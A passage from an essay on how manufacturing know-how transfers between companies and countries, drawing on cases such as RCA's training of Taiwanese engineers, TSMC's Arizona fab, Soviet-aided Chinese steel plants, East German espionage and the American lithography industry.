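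Ibuka then returned to America with Kazuo Iwama, who managed tape recorder production. Iwama sent reports on Western Electric's methods back to Tokyo, where the engineers built and tested a transistor by hand a week before he came home. By January 1955 the company was manufacturing transistors and had a radio to put them in.

Iwama's colleagues succeeded with written reports, which none of the laser builders in Collins's study did. One advantage was that their correspondent was an engineer from their own company, who knew what they needed to be told and could presumably go back and ask. Another was that they began with the point-contact transistor, an early and fairly crude type. A radio needed junction transistors that worked at high frequencies, and EBSCO's *Sony Develops the Pocket-Sized Transistor Radio* describes an extremely high failure rate when the company tried to make these. With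 the licence and the visit, the company had a first working device within months, but it had to work out for itself how to make good ones cheaply.

### Engineers who took their skills with them

Process skill also spread through people who changed employers. William Shockley, one of the transistor's inventors, left Bell Labs and opened his own laboratory in California in 1956. Eight of his staff resigned the next year and founded Fairchild Semiconductor, where one of them, Jean Hoerni, invented the planar process that Soviet engineers later struggled to reproduce. Fairchild's employees later left to start many companies of their own, which people called the Fairchildren. Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore, two of the original eight, founded Intel in 1968.

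Shockley and Fairchild's owners didn't choose to give this know-how away, so these were not assisted transfers. But each new firm began with people who had already run the processes together and knew which problems to expect, so it could skip much of what a licensee had to learn. Experience alone doesn't explain their success, since the founders were also exceptional inventors who found investors, and historians have given less attention to the companies that failed.

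### RCA trains Taiwan's engineers

In the early 1970s, workers in Taiwan assembled and packaged chips for foreign companies, but no Taiwanese company could make one. The government set up the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) in 1973 to bring in new industries. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Pan Wen-yuan, a Chinese-American engineer at RCA, drew up a plan to license the company's chip technology, and the government agreed to spend $10 million on it. By then RCA had given up on computers, but it was strong in CMOS, a type of circuit that uses little power.

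ITRI asked RCA for an older process, which made features of about 7 microns when American firms had reached 3. Chang and Hsu (1998), in *The Development Strategies for Taiwan’s Semiconductor Industry*, explain that the older process gave consistent results and came with complete documents, plenty of skilled technicians and equipment that worked. RCA had probably already found most of the process's faults, and it presumably had less to lose by teaching it.

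The two sides signed on 5 March 1976. ITRI sent 19 engineers to RCA the next month, according to Taiwan Today's *Veteran tells story of Taiwan’s semiconductor industry* (2010), an interview with Chintay Shih, who led the process technology team. More followed, and the Taiwanese magazine Business Next puts the total at 35 to 40 people, who stayed for six to twelve months, while other accounts give about 30. Some studied chip design in New Jersey, while others studied manufacturing in Ohio, quality checks in California or equipment management in Florida.

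Some of what they learned had little to do with electronics. In the Computer History Museum's *Taiwanese IT Pioneers* (2011), Robert Tsao, who later ran one of the resulting companies, recalls spending only two months at RCA, where he studied how it planned production and supplies. He brought back its complete set of rules, and Taiwanese chipmakers basically kept using them.

Tsao had to go home early because of a dispute over machines. RCA would guarantee the plant's yield only if ITRI bought the same equipment RCA used. Intel later adopted Copy Exactly! for much the same reason. But Taiwanese law required public bidding for large government purchases, and the winning bidder might have offered different equipment. Tsao went to the audit office every week to ask for an exception. He eventually bought the machines through a state trading agency in New York, using what he calls a loophole and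 admits was illegal, and the authorities investigated him for almost a year. The military also delayed a magnetic tape containing a chip design, which ITRI had to send abroad because nobody in Taiwan could make the mask. Officials couldn't read the tape, and the inspector they assigned didn't understand it either. Any of these problems could have ruined the transfer, even though they didn't involve know-how.

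### What the pilot plant achieved

ITRI built its plant while the engineers were away and began a pilot run at the end of 1977, less than two years after the contract. Tsao's interviewer had heard that RCA promised a yield of only 17% and that the plant reached 70 to 80%. Asterisk says the plant reached 70% within six months, compared with 50% at RCA's own factories. Shih also remembers passing RCA, but "in a few years" rather than within six months.

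ITRI did better than its teacher, RCA, which Tsao attributes to ITRI's new machines and the low target RCA had set. He adds that ITRI's staff were overqualified, with several Princeton doctorates among them, and that it was almost a waste to use them only for manufacturing. This agrees with Hatch and Mowery's finding that yields rise when a fab has engineers free to study its failures. The comparison may also overstate Taiwan's advantage, because the pilot plant made simple watch chips and RCA's factories may have been making harder ones.

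Taiwan also had some experience with semiconductors already, and its engineers could follow what RCA taught. National Chiao Tung University had a semiconductor laboratory by 1964, according to another interview in the Computer History Museum's series *Taiwanese IT Pioneers* (2012). Taiwan Insight's *A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan* (2024) reports that many of the trainees had studied abroad and that most had worked in the local electronics industry.

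### From ITRI to UMC and TSMC

In 1980 ITRI set up United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC) to make chips commercially. UMC started pilot production in April 1982 and was breaking even by November. Asterisk says that ITRI gave UMC the pilot plant, but Tsao, who took charge of UMC in those years, told the Computer History Museum that ITRI kept the plant and used it to compete with UMC. He may have wanted to stress how little help he got, but he was in a position to know.

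Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) followed in 1987 with a different business, making only chips that other companies had designed. Chang and Hsu report that about 150 technical staff moved to it from ITRI, which also rented it a newer laboratory to use as its first fab. The Dutch company Philips supplied capital and further technology. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, and the National Academies' *21st Century Manufacturing* (2013) quotes a study that found he filled the management with people trained in America, most of them his former colleagues there. TSMC's first fab therefore drew on the experience of at least four organisations, and only part of its skill came from the year at RCA.

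RCA's process was soon out of date. ITRI moved from 7 microns to 3 between 1979 and 1983, and to 1 micron by 1988. When it wanted to go below 1 micron, foreign firms were reluctant to sell it a process, so in 1990 it began to develop its own. Chipmakers that joined the project had to send engineers to work in ITRI's laboratory, and in return each got all the results. In April 1993 the laboratory successfully made a trial batch of 16-megabit DRAMs. The lessons at RCA seem to have mattered mainly because they gave Taiwan people who could learn the next process with less help.

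ITRI also planned for many of these people to leave, which a private firm would be unlikely to do. According to Asterisk, it aimed to lose 15% of its staff each year, and about 85% of those who left joined Taiwanese firms. By the late 1990s, about 40% of managers at companies in the Hsinchu science park, where most of the industry was based, had worked at ITRI.

### Korea buys, licenses and hires

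Korean firms relied less on a single source of know-how. *Explaining Variations in Semiconductor Catch-up Strategies in China, Korea, Malaysia and Taiwan* (Rasiah, Kong and colleagues, 2008) traces Samsung's entry into the chip industry to 1975, when it bought a local chip firm that had opened the year before. Samsung imported and adapted machines, took over struggling foreign companies, and hired Korean engineers who had worked for foreign chipmakers. In 1983 it licensed a 64K DRAM design from the American company Micron.

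Rasiah and colleagues say that Samsung reached the technological frontier in DRAMs in 1984. That looks too early, because Samsung was only starting to produce the 64K chip that year, and Japanese firms had already moved on to 256K. Still, Samsung went from buying a licence to leading the world in memory chips within about ten years. The licence covered only a design, and Rasiah and colleagues think the engineers Samsung hired brought the tacit knowledge.

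Song, Almeida and Wu (2001), in *Mobility of engineers and cross-border knowledge building*, used patents to trace such engineers. A patent names its inventors and their employer, so an engineer named first under an American firm and later under a Korean or Taiwanese one has probably moved. The study found that knowledge then flowed from the old employer to the new one more than one would otherwise expect, as engineers who had moved from the United States built their later inventions on the knowledge of their former firms. Interviews at the companies also suggested that these engineers had played a significant part in catching up.

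This is useful evidence because it goes beyond the memories of a few successful founders. However, patents record inventions, which are codified by definition, and show almost nothing about whether an engineer could run a furnace reliably. The firms also didn't hire at random. A company that was about to improve anyway may have found it easier to attract good engineers from America, in which case the engineers didn't cause all the progress credited to them.

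### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC now transfers its own know-how abroad. In 2020 it announced that it would build a fab in Phoenix, Arizona, and it broke ground the next year. Because TSMC owns both the Arizona fab and the Taiwanese fabs it is modeled on, it has no reason to withhold knowledge from the new plant. It sent hundreds of newly hired American engineers to Taiwan for training, many for a year or more, and in 2024 about half of the roughly 2,200 employees in Arizona had come from Taiwan.

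The start was still difficult. Fortune (2024) reports that TSMC couldn't find enough skilled people to install its most advanced equipment, and that it had disputes with workers over safety and management until it reached an accord with the construction unions in late 2023. TSMC put off full production at the first fab from 2024 to 2025, and at the second from 2026 to 2027 or 2028. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, complained that every step of construction needed a permit and that the work took at least twice as long as in Taiwan.

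The shortage of installers, unlike the permit problems and labour disputes, was partly a lack of know-how. Connecting a lithography machine to its power, gas and cooling supplies is a skilled job that few American builders had had the chance to practise. But these are building skills, so the shortage is not evidence of whether engineers in Arizona could run TSMC's process.

That part went quickly once the machines were in place. The fab began trial production on a 4 nm process in April 2024, and Silicon UK's *TSMC Arizona Chip Plant Yields 4 Percent Higher Than Taiwan* quotes Wei calling the result "highly satisfactory, with a very good yield". Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Arizona fab delivers 4% more yield than comparable facilities in Taiwan* reports that Rick Cassidy, the president of TSMC's American business, said in an October webinar that the yield was 4% better than at comparable plants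 in Taiwan. TSMC had an interest in good news, since it was due to receive $6.6 billion from the American government, and it didn't publish the yields themselves. But customers would soon have found out if the claim was wrong. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that TSMC dates the start of high-volume production to late 2024, and that Apple expects more than 100 million chips from the fab in 2026.

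Like RCA, TSMC transferred a process it already knew well. Its fabs in Taiwan had been making 4 nm chips since 2022, so Arizona could begin with recipes that engineers had been correcting for two years. The gap for the next process, 3 nm, is longer. TSMC started volume production in Taiwan at the end of 2022 and plans to start in Arizona in the second half of 2027, nearly five years later. The building for this second fab was finished in 2025, and *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gives the last quarter of 2026 as the date for moving in its equipment. After that, TSMC has to raise the yield, and customers have to check that their designs work on the new line.

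Borecraft's *TSMC’s Arizona fab is finally profitable after $1.25B in losses* (2026) cites an estimate by Lisa Su, head of the chip designer AMD, that chips from Arizona cost 5 to 20% more than the same chips from Taiwan. If Cassidy's figure is right, poor yield can't be the reason, because a 4% higher yield in Arizona would make each working chip about 4% cheaper at the same cost per wafer. The difference must then come from wages, construction, supplies and the smaller scale of the site, or from customers' willingness to pay extra for an American source.

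TSMC can afford this. According to MarketBeat (2026), its managers expected the foreign fabs, including those outside America, to reduce its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and 3 to 4 later. TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) still gives a gross margin of 67.7%. The Arizona subsidiary's profits have fluctuated. Taiwan News reports that they fell by 99% in one quarter of 2025, from NT$4.2 billion to NT$41 million, and that investors expected the second fab to keep them under pressure. Chen writes that the first fab was contributing to profits by July 2026.

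On 4 December 2026 TSMC broke ground on a fifth Arizona fab, part of a plan that GeekRadar puts at $265 billion. The project has clearly succeeded as a way for TSMC to make chips in America. How much know-how Americans have gained is less certain. TSMC still develops its new processes in Taiwan, and so many of the people who brought the first fab up to speed were TSMC veterans from there that a good yield isn't evidence that the fab could run as well without them.

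### Why the same help did not work everywhere

Brazil had a comparable deal with RCA, and its engineers were training at the Ohio plant at the same time as Shih, but their project failed. Shih told Taiwan Today that Brazil lacked the necessary conditions, and he credited Taiwan's success to its policies, supply of talent and business environment. His remark about Brazil is one sentence from a man whose own project succeeded, so it doesn't establish which condition Brazil was missing. But if he is right that Brazil had a comparable deal, training at RCA was not enough.

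An owner helps transfer only the work it wants to move, and in Malaysia the owners wanted cheap assembly. American chip companies began to open plants there in 1971, and by 1976 Intel, AMD and Hewlett Packard had all arrived. They had every reason to make these plants work, and the plants did work, but they assembled chips from wafers made elsewhere. Motorola later made wafers in Malaysia, using only old transistor technology, and closed the plant in the late 1990s. Rasiah and colleagues found that more than 35 years after the first plant opened, Malaysia still imported almost all the wafers it assembled. They note that the government did not treat chips as a strategic industry until 1986, and that its laboratories had little to do with the local firms.

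The successful recipients had engineers who could understand what they were shown. They either sent people to a working production line or hired people who had worked on one, and then kept them working on the same problem. Malaysia's assembly plants gave few people experience of making wafers. Brazil's engineers did get that experience, so its problems probably arose later. Business Next reports that Taiwanese officials studied failed transfers before setting up ITRI, and blamed untrained staff, too little spending on research and a lack of support after the transfer.

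Identical machines seem to have helped ITRI and TSMC, but Sony managed without them. The Soviet Union found with its Japanese plated-wire memory plant that identical machines were not enough on their own.

With the owner's help, Sony began production about a year after visiting Western Electric, and ITRI reached a pilot run less than two years after signing its contract. Malin's team in Moscow and the factories that followed it took seven years to get from an American sample to a working production line. Secrecy explains only part of the difference, because the Soviet engineers were copying an almost new product, while ITRI chose a process that RCA had already mastered. Later, when foreign firms would not sell Taiwan a newer process, ITRI took about three years to produce its first trial batch, although its engineers had by then been making chips for more than a decade.

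## What the statistics show about people, machines, documents and spying

Anyone can choose case histories to suit a theory. For example, RCA's training looks effective in Taiwan but useless in Brazil. Comparing many factories or industries gives some protection against this, as long as the ones that received help were otherwise similar to the ones that didn't.

*Technology transfer by multinational firms* (Teece, 1977) examined the cost of transferring manufacturing technology to another country in 26 projects by multinational firms. It defined this cost as the value of the resources a company uses to complete the transfer successfully, and expressed it as a share of each project's total cost. The transfer cost was a significant part of the project budget. If documents carried all the know-how, it would have been little more than the cost of copying and posting them. The cost also fell as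 firms gained experience, which fits ITRI's decision to license an older, well-tried process from RCA.

However, Teece relied on firms that agreed to cooperate, and he measured the resources needed to complete a transfer, so we can learn little from his results about transfers that failed. His measure also doesn't separate the value of the machines, documents and people involved, which would require comparing similar factories that received different combinations of them.

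### Machines with and without teachers

A political quarrel in 1960 created almost exactly this situation in China. During the 1950s the Soviet Union had agreed to help China build the 156 Projects, a set of large industrial sites, mostly in heavy industry. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) followed the 304 steel plants among them for four decades. Each plant was supposed to duplicate a Soviet one, using modern Soviet machines and blueprints, and Soviet experts were supposed to spend about three years there training its engineers, supervisors and technicians.

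The machines and the experts came late, so the plants started work with old Chinese equipment. In July 1960 the Soviet Union suddenly withdrew its experts and stopped deliveries. By then 98 plants had received machines and training, 91 had received only machines, and 115 had received neither.

Three of the plants, at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan, were meant to copy the same blast furnace works in Volgograd. The furnaces for Baotou and Tangshan left the Soviet Union in 1957, but a fire destroyed the one for Taiyuan. The experts were delayed because they first had to learn to run the new furnaces, and their translators were slow to learn Chinese. They trained the staff at Baotou but had to go home before they reached Tangshan. The economist Gardner Clark visited all three plants in the early 1960s. He found systematic quality control and good steel at Baotou. At Tangshan the workers were "copying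 Soviet designs and products without thinking" and scrapping an enormous amount of what they made. Taiyuan was still using equipment like that of a 1930s factory.

Giorcelli and Li argue that this kind of luck, rather than a plant's promise, decided what each plant received. The Chinese government could hardly move machines to its favourite plants, because each set was designed for a particular plant. Before the transfers, the three groups of plants had similar output, productivity and workforces, and their output had followed the same trend for five years.

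Seven years after delivery, plants that received only machines made 12% more steel than plants that had received nothing, but this lead then shrank and was no longer statistically significant after 20 years. Plants that also received training made 8% more steel than the machines-only plants after two years, 19% more after 20 and 49% more after 40. They used similar numbers of workers and amounts of iron and coke.

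Some of the gain came from simple methods. The Soviet experts taught a way of sampling molten iron that cut the time to find its chemical composition from 50 minutes to two, so workers could correct a batch while they were still making it. Plants that received training also did more preventive maintenance and lost fewer hours to unexpected breakdowns, and customers rejected less of their steel.

The training mattered even more once the Soviet machines were out of date. By the late 1960s steelmakers abroad were adopting continuous casting, which turns molten metal directly into slabs or bars without first pouring it into moulds. Compared with plants that had received nothing, the trained plants were much more likely to adopt it and to develop a newer way of making steel with oxygen, even though China was then largely cut off from foreign suppliers. The machines-only plants were no more likely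 to do either. Trained engineers can help choose or build new machines when the old ones lose their advantage. ITRI's engineers did much the same in Taiwan when they moved on from RCA's process.

Giorcelli and Li also looked at the other industries in the 156 Projects, using less detailed data. In 1985 the firms that had received both kinds of help had 41.5% more value added (the value of their output minus that of the materials and services they bought) than firms that had received only machines. Between 1998 and 2013 the difference was 52%.

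### What did the training add?

The machines-only plants had blueprints, so the results are strong evidence that blueprints and machines together were not enough. They are weaker evidence about tacit knowledge, because the trained plants may have had better documents as well as better teachers. The Soviet experts taught mathematics, physics and chemistry, and shared technical data and product designs. Giorcelli and Li add that the experts took the relevant materials with them when they left. Somebody could presumably have described the two-minute sampling method in a few pages, but the staff at Tangshan had nobody to tell them that they needed it.

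No plant received training without machines, so the study can't show what teachers would have achieved with the old Chinese equipment. The 49% reflects both the three years of lessons and the technical schools and research laboratories that trained plants opened, which became especially valuable when the Cultural Revolution closed many schools and universities. In an open economy, the untrained plants might have hired engineers from elsewhere and caught up sooner. But the gap kept growing after China began opening to foreign trade in 1978, so isolation can't be the whole explanation.

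The data may also be unreliable, because they come from internal reports in a planned economy, where managers had reasons to exaggerate. Giorcelli and Li think large falsifications were unlikely, because other firms in the industry checked the reports and customers knew how much steel had arrived. They also find the same pattern in separate records of which technologies each plant adopted. Exaggeration would explain the results only if trained plants exaggerated more than the others, by a margin that grew for 40 years.

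A successful plant doesn't necessarily make its region prosper. Giorcelli and Li discuss a 2022 study by Heblich and colleagues, who found that counties with one of the 156 Projects were ahead of similar counties in the 1980s but had lost the whole advantage by 2010. Heblich and colleagues blame overspecialisation and a lack of innovation. Giorcelli and Li's own findings are compatible with this, because they compare plants within the programme with each other, not places that had a plant with places that never did.

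### What East Germany gained from spying

East Germany's foreign intelligence service stole documents on a huge scale, and the files of its parent ministry, the Stasi, make it possible to test whether such documents are useful without the people who wrote them. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, studied the information that informants in the West supplied from 1970 to 1989. They assigned 151,627 items to 16 industries using the keywords that Stasi staff had recorded for each one.

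The study measures total factor productivity, the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital. According to a 2017 draft, Glitz and Meyersson compared the number of items that arrived for each industry over three years, relative to its output, with the change in its productivity gap with West Germany over the next three. They allowed for lasting differences between industries, events that affected all industries in a given year, and both countries' own research, using patent applications as a rough measure.

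Industries that received more information caught up faster, or at least fell behind more slowly. ITIF (2022), an American technology think tank, cites the published estimate that each standard deviation of extra information reduced the gap by 7.3 percentage points. Glitz and Meyersson calculate that without the spying, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) expresses the same result as a gain, saying that spying kept East German productivity about 15% higher than it would otherwise have been.

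Stolen documents can therefore be useful, but the gain was small compared with the remaining productivity gap. In the draft, West German productivity in 1989 was still almost three times East Germany's. The draft also implied that spying had raised East German productivity relative to West Germany's by only about 6%, less than half the published figure, so the estimate depends a good deal on the method of calculation.

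Glitz and Meyersson tested whether the Stasi had simply spied most on industries that were going to catch up anyway. They first used only the variation that came from informants who were already in place in 1970, and then used the drop in information when productive informants stopped reporting. In the draft, both methods gave larger effects than the main one. They also checked whether East German spying predicted how other developed countries did relative to West Germany. It shouldn't have, and they found no significant link in 17 of 18 cases.

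The online appendix to the published article, however, shows that if spying had no effect, chance would still produce a result as large as the main estimate for output per worker about one time in eight. When Glitz and Meyersson used one-year periods instead of three-year ones, the check based on departing informants gave an estimate in the opposite direction, although a very imprecise one. Some instability is to be expected with only 16 industries. I trust the direction of the finding more than the 13.3% figure.

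### Good documents and capable readers

Most of what the spies sent was probably of little use. The Stasi began grading the items in 1980 and rated only 2.8% of those it graded "very valuable". In the draft's estimates, these had by far the largest effect per item on productivity, while those graded "valuable" or "average" had no clear effect. Low-graded items seemed to help too, so either the grades or the estimates were unreliable. Still, it seems likely that a few good documents were worth more than many ordinary ones.

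The information also helped most where East German productivity was already close to the West's. The draft sorts the cases into four groups, from the smallest initial productivity gap to the largest. An item of information had about six times as much effect in the first group as in the third, and no statistically clear effect in the fourth. Glitz and Meyersson suggest that the stronger industries were better able to absorb the information.

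Spying also had a drawback, because industries that received more stolen information applied for fewer patents of their own. The draft estimates that without the spying, extra East German research would have made up for about a quarter of the lost productivity. The historian Kristie Macrakis calls the whole programme a failure, arguing that the secrecy it required clashed with the openness that good research needs. The productivity figures don't support that verdict for industry as a whole, but her objection is more persuasive for electronics.

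About two thirds of the items concerned computers, electronics and office machines. In November 1986, the head of Carl Zeiss Jena, an optics and electronics firm, formally asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a 1-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered manufacturing information and a chip in 1988, and the files record the request as partly fulfilled. Yet according to the draft, West German productivity in this sector rose from 4.8 times East Germany's in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989.

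Glitz and Meyersson calculate that without spying the gap would have reached 6.6 times. The stolen material may have helped East German electronics less than this suggests, because they assume in the calculation that an item was equally useful in every industry. But they also found that items were less useful where the gap was wide, and their appendix shows that electronics had the fourth-widest average gap of the 16 industries. Spying didn't stop the sector from falling further behind, and Soviet chipmakers had a similar experience with stolen samples and machines.

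More recent cases show the damage to the victims. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2025) covers 164 publicly known incidents involving American firms, about 80% of them for China's benefit. Within five years, revenue and research spending at the targeted firms were roughly 40% lower than would otherwise be expected. Firms whose spies were caught before they passed anything on had no such loss, so the theft itself probably caused it.

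These losses don't show how much manufacturing know-how the thieves acquired. In one case, a manager gave an irrigation company's pricing plans to a Chinese competitor, which could then undercut the company without learning to make anything better. The losses were also concentrated in industries that spend relatively little on research, where the valuable technology is probably well established. The sample contains only incidents that became public. Even so, such losses would be hard to explain if stolen information were generally useless.

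### Technical books in Japanese

A published translation can reach everyone who reads the language, unlike the documents that spies deliver in secret to a few engineers. After the Meiji Restoration of 1868, Japan's new government had Western technical knowledge translated and published on a very large scale. *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025) uses this effort to test whether countries needed technical knowledge in their own language to industrialise.

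Data on many countries and colonies in the late nineteenth century show that countries with access to written technical knowledge shifted towards industries that stood to gain from the technologies of the first Industrial Revolution, while other regions didn't. This comparison alone would be weak evidence that written knowledge caused the shift, because countries with many technical books were usually richer and better educated too.

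Japan makes the argument much stronger because its supply of technical literature changed so quickly. Juhász and colleagues found the same shift there, but only after the government had codified a vast amount of technical knowledge. In an earlier version of the study, productivity grew faster in the industries that could benefit from Western knowledge only once Japanese readers had roughly as much of it as German readers had in 1870. Japan's geography and culture can't easily explain the timing of this change. According to *Not Lost In Translation* (2024), a Marginal Revolution blog post about the study, Japan went from exporting mainly raw products to specialising in manufactured exports in less than 15 years.

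This is the best statistical evidence that codified knowledge matters in its own right. In the dispute over codification, it supports the economists, who think that people can write down much of what looks tacit. Western engineers had already written this knowledge down, but most Japanese readers needed a translation.

The main difficulty is that the Meiji government also hired foreign engineers, sent students abroad and imported machinery, all of which could have helped the same industries in the same years. The comparison with other countries makes it less likely that these policies alone explain the result, but it can't rule out that the books helped so much because there were people who could explain them. Juhász and colleagues claim only that written knowledge was necessary, not that it was enough.

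The technology was also old by the time Japan adopted it. Engineers in Britain and elsewhere had been improving steam engines and textile machinery for generations, with plenty of time to describe them. A late nineteenth-century reader was in a better position than the physicists who tried in 1971 to build a new laser from the first few articles about it.

### Comparing the channels

| Study | What moved | Industries | Main finding |
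|---|---|---|---|
| Teece | Manufacturing know-how, by all channels together | Manufacturing by multinational firms | Transfer had a real cost, which fell with experience |
| Giorcelli and Li | Machines and blueprints, with or without teachers | Mainly steel | With teachers, 49% more output after 40 years than with machines alone |
| Glitz and Meyersson | Stolen documents and samples | 16 industrial sectors | Productivity ratio 13.3% lower without spying |
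| Juhász and colleagues | Translated technical knowledge | Industries of the first Industrial Revolution | Industries shifted only after codification |

We can't rank the channels by these numbers, because the studies measure different outcomes over different periods. A 49% gain for individual steel plants and a 13.3% change in a national productivity ratio are not on the same scale.

Blueprints did little lasting good in China, while books transformed industry in Japan. The readers' technical knowledge probably explains much of the difference. In 1957 fewer than 35% of the engineering and technical staff in Chinese factories had any education beyond technical middle school. Japan's translations taught general technical knowledge as well as particular designs, and Soviet experts taught such knowledge in China through classes in physics and chemistry. A blueprint for one furnace is useful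 mainly to somebody who already has that knowledge. In East Germany, the industries whose engineers had it gained the most from stolen documents.

Documents and teachers mostly complement each other. Once a country has capable engineers, documents can save them a great deal of work. Without such engineers, even a complete set of modern machines may give a country only a temporary lead. The patent evidence on engineers who moved to Korea and Taiwan is consistent with this.

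None of the four studies specifically covers anything as complicated as a modern fab. Training may matter more there than in steel, because small improvements compound over many steps. Suppose better-trained staff raise the success rate of each step from 99.5% to 99.8%. If a product takes 20 steps, the share that comes out right rises from about 90% to 96%. With 1,000 steps, it rises from 0.7% to 13.5%, or about twentyfold. This calculation assumes the steps are independent, which real steps aren't. Faults also matter more in chips, because a chip with a fatal fault is worthless, while a steel plant can often sell imperfect steel at a discount. The 49% from Chinese steel may therefore understate the value of skilled teachers in chipmaking.

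On the other hand, chipmakers can buy machines that contain far more of the necessary know-how than a 1950s blast furnace did, and a buyer with the manufacturer's support doesn't have to work everything out again. This could make training less important for some steps. East German electronics is the closest these studies come to a test. The East Germans had many documents and some samples, but no help from the owners, and they failed to catch up with the West. They also lacked free access to Western equipment and materials, so we can't attribute their failure to a lack of teachers alone.

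## Supplier networks and the decline of American lithography

East German chipmakers lacked machines and materials that a Western chipmaker could buy. A company in California didn't have to know how to grind a lens or purify silicon, because its suppliers did. The ability to make advanced chips therefore belonged to a network of firms, and no single firm could have rebuilt it.

Even a leading country can lose part of its supplier network. American companies' share of the world market for lithography machines fell from nearly 90% in the late 1970s to less than 20% in the late 1980s, according to *Benchmarking Semiconductor Lithography Equipment Development & Sourcing Practices Among Leading-Edge U.S. Manufacturers* (Pieczulewski, 1995). These companies had their own drawings and experienced engineers, and no embargo kept them from buying parts.

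### When every part has to work

A simple model by Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, helps explain why one weak supplier can do so much damage. He named it after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other components. Production consists of n tasks, each with a quality q, the share of the product's maximum value that remains on average after somebody has done the task. A q of 0.95 can mean a 5% chance of ruining the product or a certain loss of 5% of its value. Expected output is

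y = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

Here k is the amount of capital, α determines how much extra capital raises output, and B is the output per worker, with one unit of capital, if everyone works perfectly. Because the formula multiplies the qualities, small differences compound, as they do over the many steps of making a chip. If a product needs 100 inputs and each is right 99% of the time, output is 0.99^100, or about 37%, of its potential. At 95%, it is 0.6%, about one-sixtieth as much.

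Kremer assumes that quantity can't replace quality within a production chain. This is roughly true of lithography. A fab can buy two slow machines instead of one fast one, but it can't replace a sharp lens with two blurry ones.

The value of a good supplier also depends on how good the other suppliers are. Suppose a machine has ten critical parts, and one supplier raises the share of its parts that work from 90% to 99%. The share of working machines rises by about 8 percentage points if the other nine parts each work 99% of the time, but by only about 1 point if they each work 80% of the time. Buyers who already have good parts will therefore pay the most for another good one. Kremer uses this reasoning to explain why highly skilled workers end up working together, and it applies equally to firms.

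A bottleneck hurts everyone else in the chain. Halving the quality of two tasks cuts both output and the reward for improving any other task by 75%. Trade restrictions are especially harmful in this model because they stop firms from importing what their own country makes badly. A firm can make the missing input itself, as McDonald's did with beef in Russia, but then more tasks can go wrong. The Soviet plated-wire memory plant had a bottleneck because it used poor Soviet metals with good Japanese equipment.

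Kremer shows that the model fits several broad facts, such as that rich countries tend to specialise in complicated products, but he accepts that each could have other causes. The formula also overstates losses where firms can inspect parts and reject bad ones before assembly, although firms must still pay for the rejected parts and know what to inspect.

### Countries as holders of capabilities

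In a 2009 article, César Hidalgo and Ricardo Hausmann applied a similar idea to whole countries. They treat a country as a collection of capabilities, such as skills, institutions and infrastructure, many of which it can't import. A country can make a product only if it has every capability the product needs. Hausmann compares capabilities to letters in Scrabble and products to words. An extra letter lets a player with many letters make a lot of new words, but adds few for a player with only three.

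Nobody has a list of all these capabilities, so Hidalgo and Hausmann infer them from exports. They count a country as making a product if its share of world exports of that product is at least as large as its share of world exports overall. They then count how many products each country makes and how many countries make each product. A country that makes many products that few others make probably has many capabilities. They refine these counts into an index of economic complexity by averaging the rarity of a country's products, then the diversity of the countries that make those products, and so on until the ranking settles. Countries that ranked higher than their income would predict tended to grow faster afterwards.

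The main criticism of the index is that it relies on exports, which show where a product was shipped from, and the capabilities may be elsewhere. Malaysia exported chips for decades while importing almost all the wafers it assembled, so its trade figures would greatly overstate its knowledge of chipmaking. In 2019 Penny Mealy, Doyne Farmer and Alexander Teytelboym also showed mathematically that the index essentially sorts countries by how similar their exports are, and that it is unrelated to how many products a country makes. It may still predict growth, but it doesn't count capabilities. The idea of complementary capabilities is more useful here than the index, which couldn't have shown which part of the American lithography network was failing.

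### GCA's lead in steppers

GCA, a Massachusetts company, created the first successful wafer stepper. In the 1970s chipmakers mostly used aligners, which exposed the whole wafer at once. According to the Chip History Center's *GCA*, the stepper could print one-micron details, about five times finer than the best aligners could, but its more accurate alignment between layers did more to win customers.

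The early machines cost twice as much as the alternatives and were much slower, according to the trade association SEMI's tribute to one of GCA's managers. An industry analyst says in the Chip History Center's *Lithography tool and competitive transition history* that they processed just 11 small wafers an hour. His firm still forecast that they would win, because it compared the cost per good chip instead of the cost per wafer, and a better yield could more than make up for a slower machine.

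GCA depended on other firms for its lenses. In the 1960s, Nikon had made lenses for photo-repeaters, the mask-making machines from which GCA developed its stepper. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan says Nikon suggested that GCA use the photo-repeater to expose wafers directly. The museum has a reason to stress Japan's role, but if it is right, one of GCA's suppliers understood the machine well enough to propose its most important use.

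GCA also had little direct contact with some customers. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Dennosuke (Dennis) Uchida* (2012), a former employee of the trading company Sumitomo recalls that GCA's equipment was one of the main products he exported from New York to Japan.

### How Nikon and Canon took the market

By 1980, Japanese chipmakers thought GCA's stepper was unreliable, slow and hard to operate. Pieczulewski quotes a former GCA executive as saying the company knew its Japanese customers had begun to set their own performance standards. GCA didn't respond, because it believed that a machine good enough for Americans should be good enough for the Japanese. Users also complained that GCA kept treating reliability problems without solving them. Fab's *How shipping junk cost America the wafer stepper*, an unsigned history, reports that senior technicians spent weeks aligning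 each machine by hand, and that the settings drifted on the way to the customer.

In 1976, Japan's government and five of its largest electronics companies started the VLSI Project, a four-year research programme. Nikon and Canon weren't members and didn't share in the results, but the project ordered prototype lithography machines from them. The payment to Canon covered only a fifth to a quarter of its development costs. Pieczulewski thinks the project's specifications were far more valuable than the money, because the two firms learned from them what five very large customers would want to buy.

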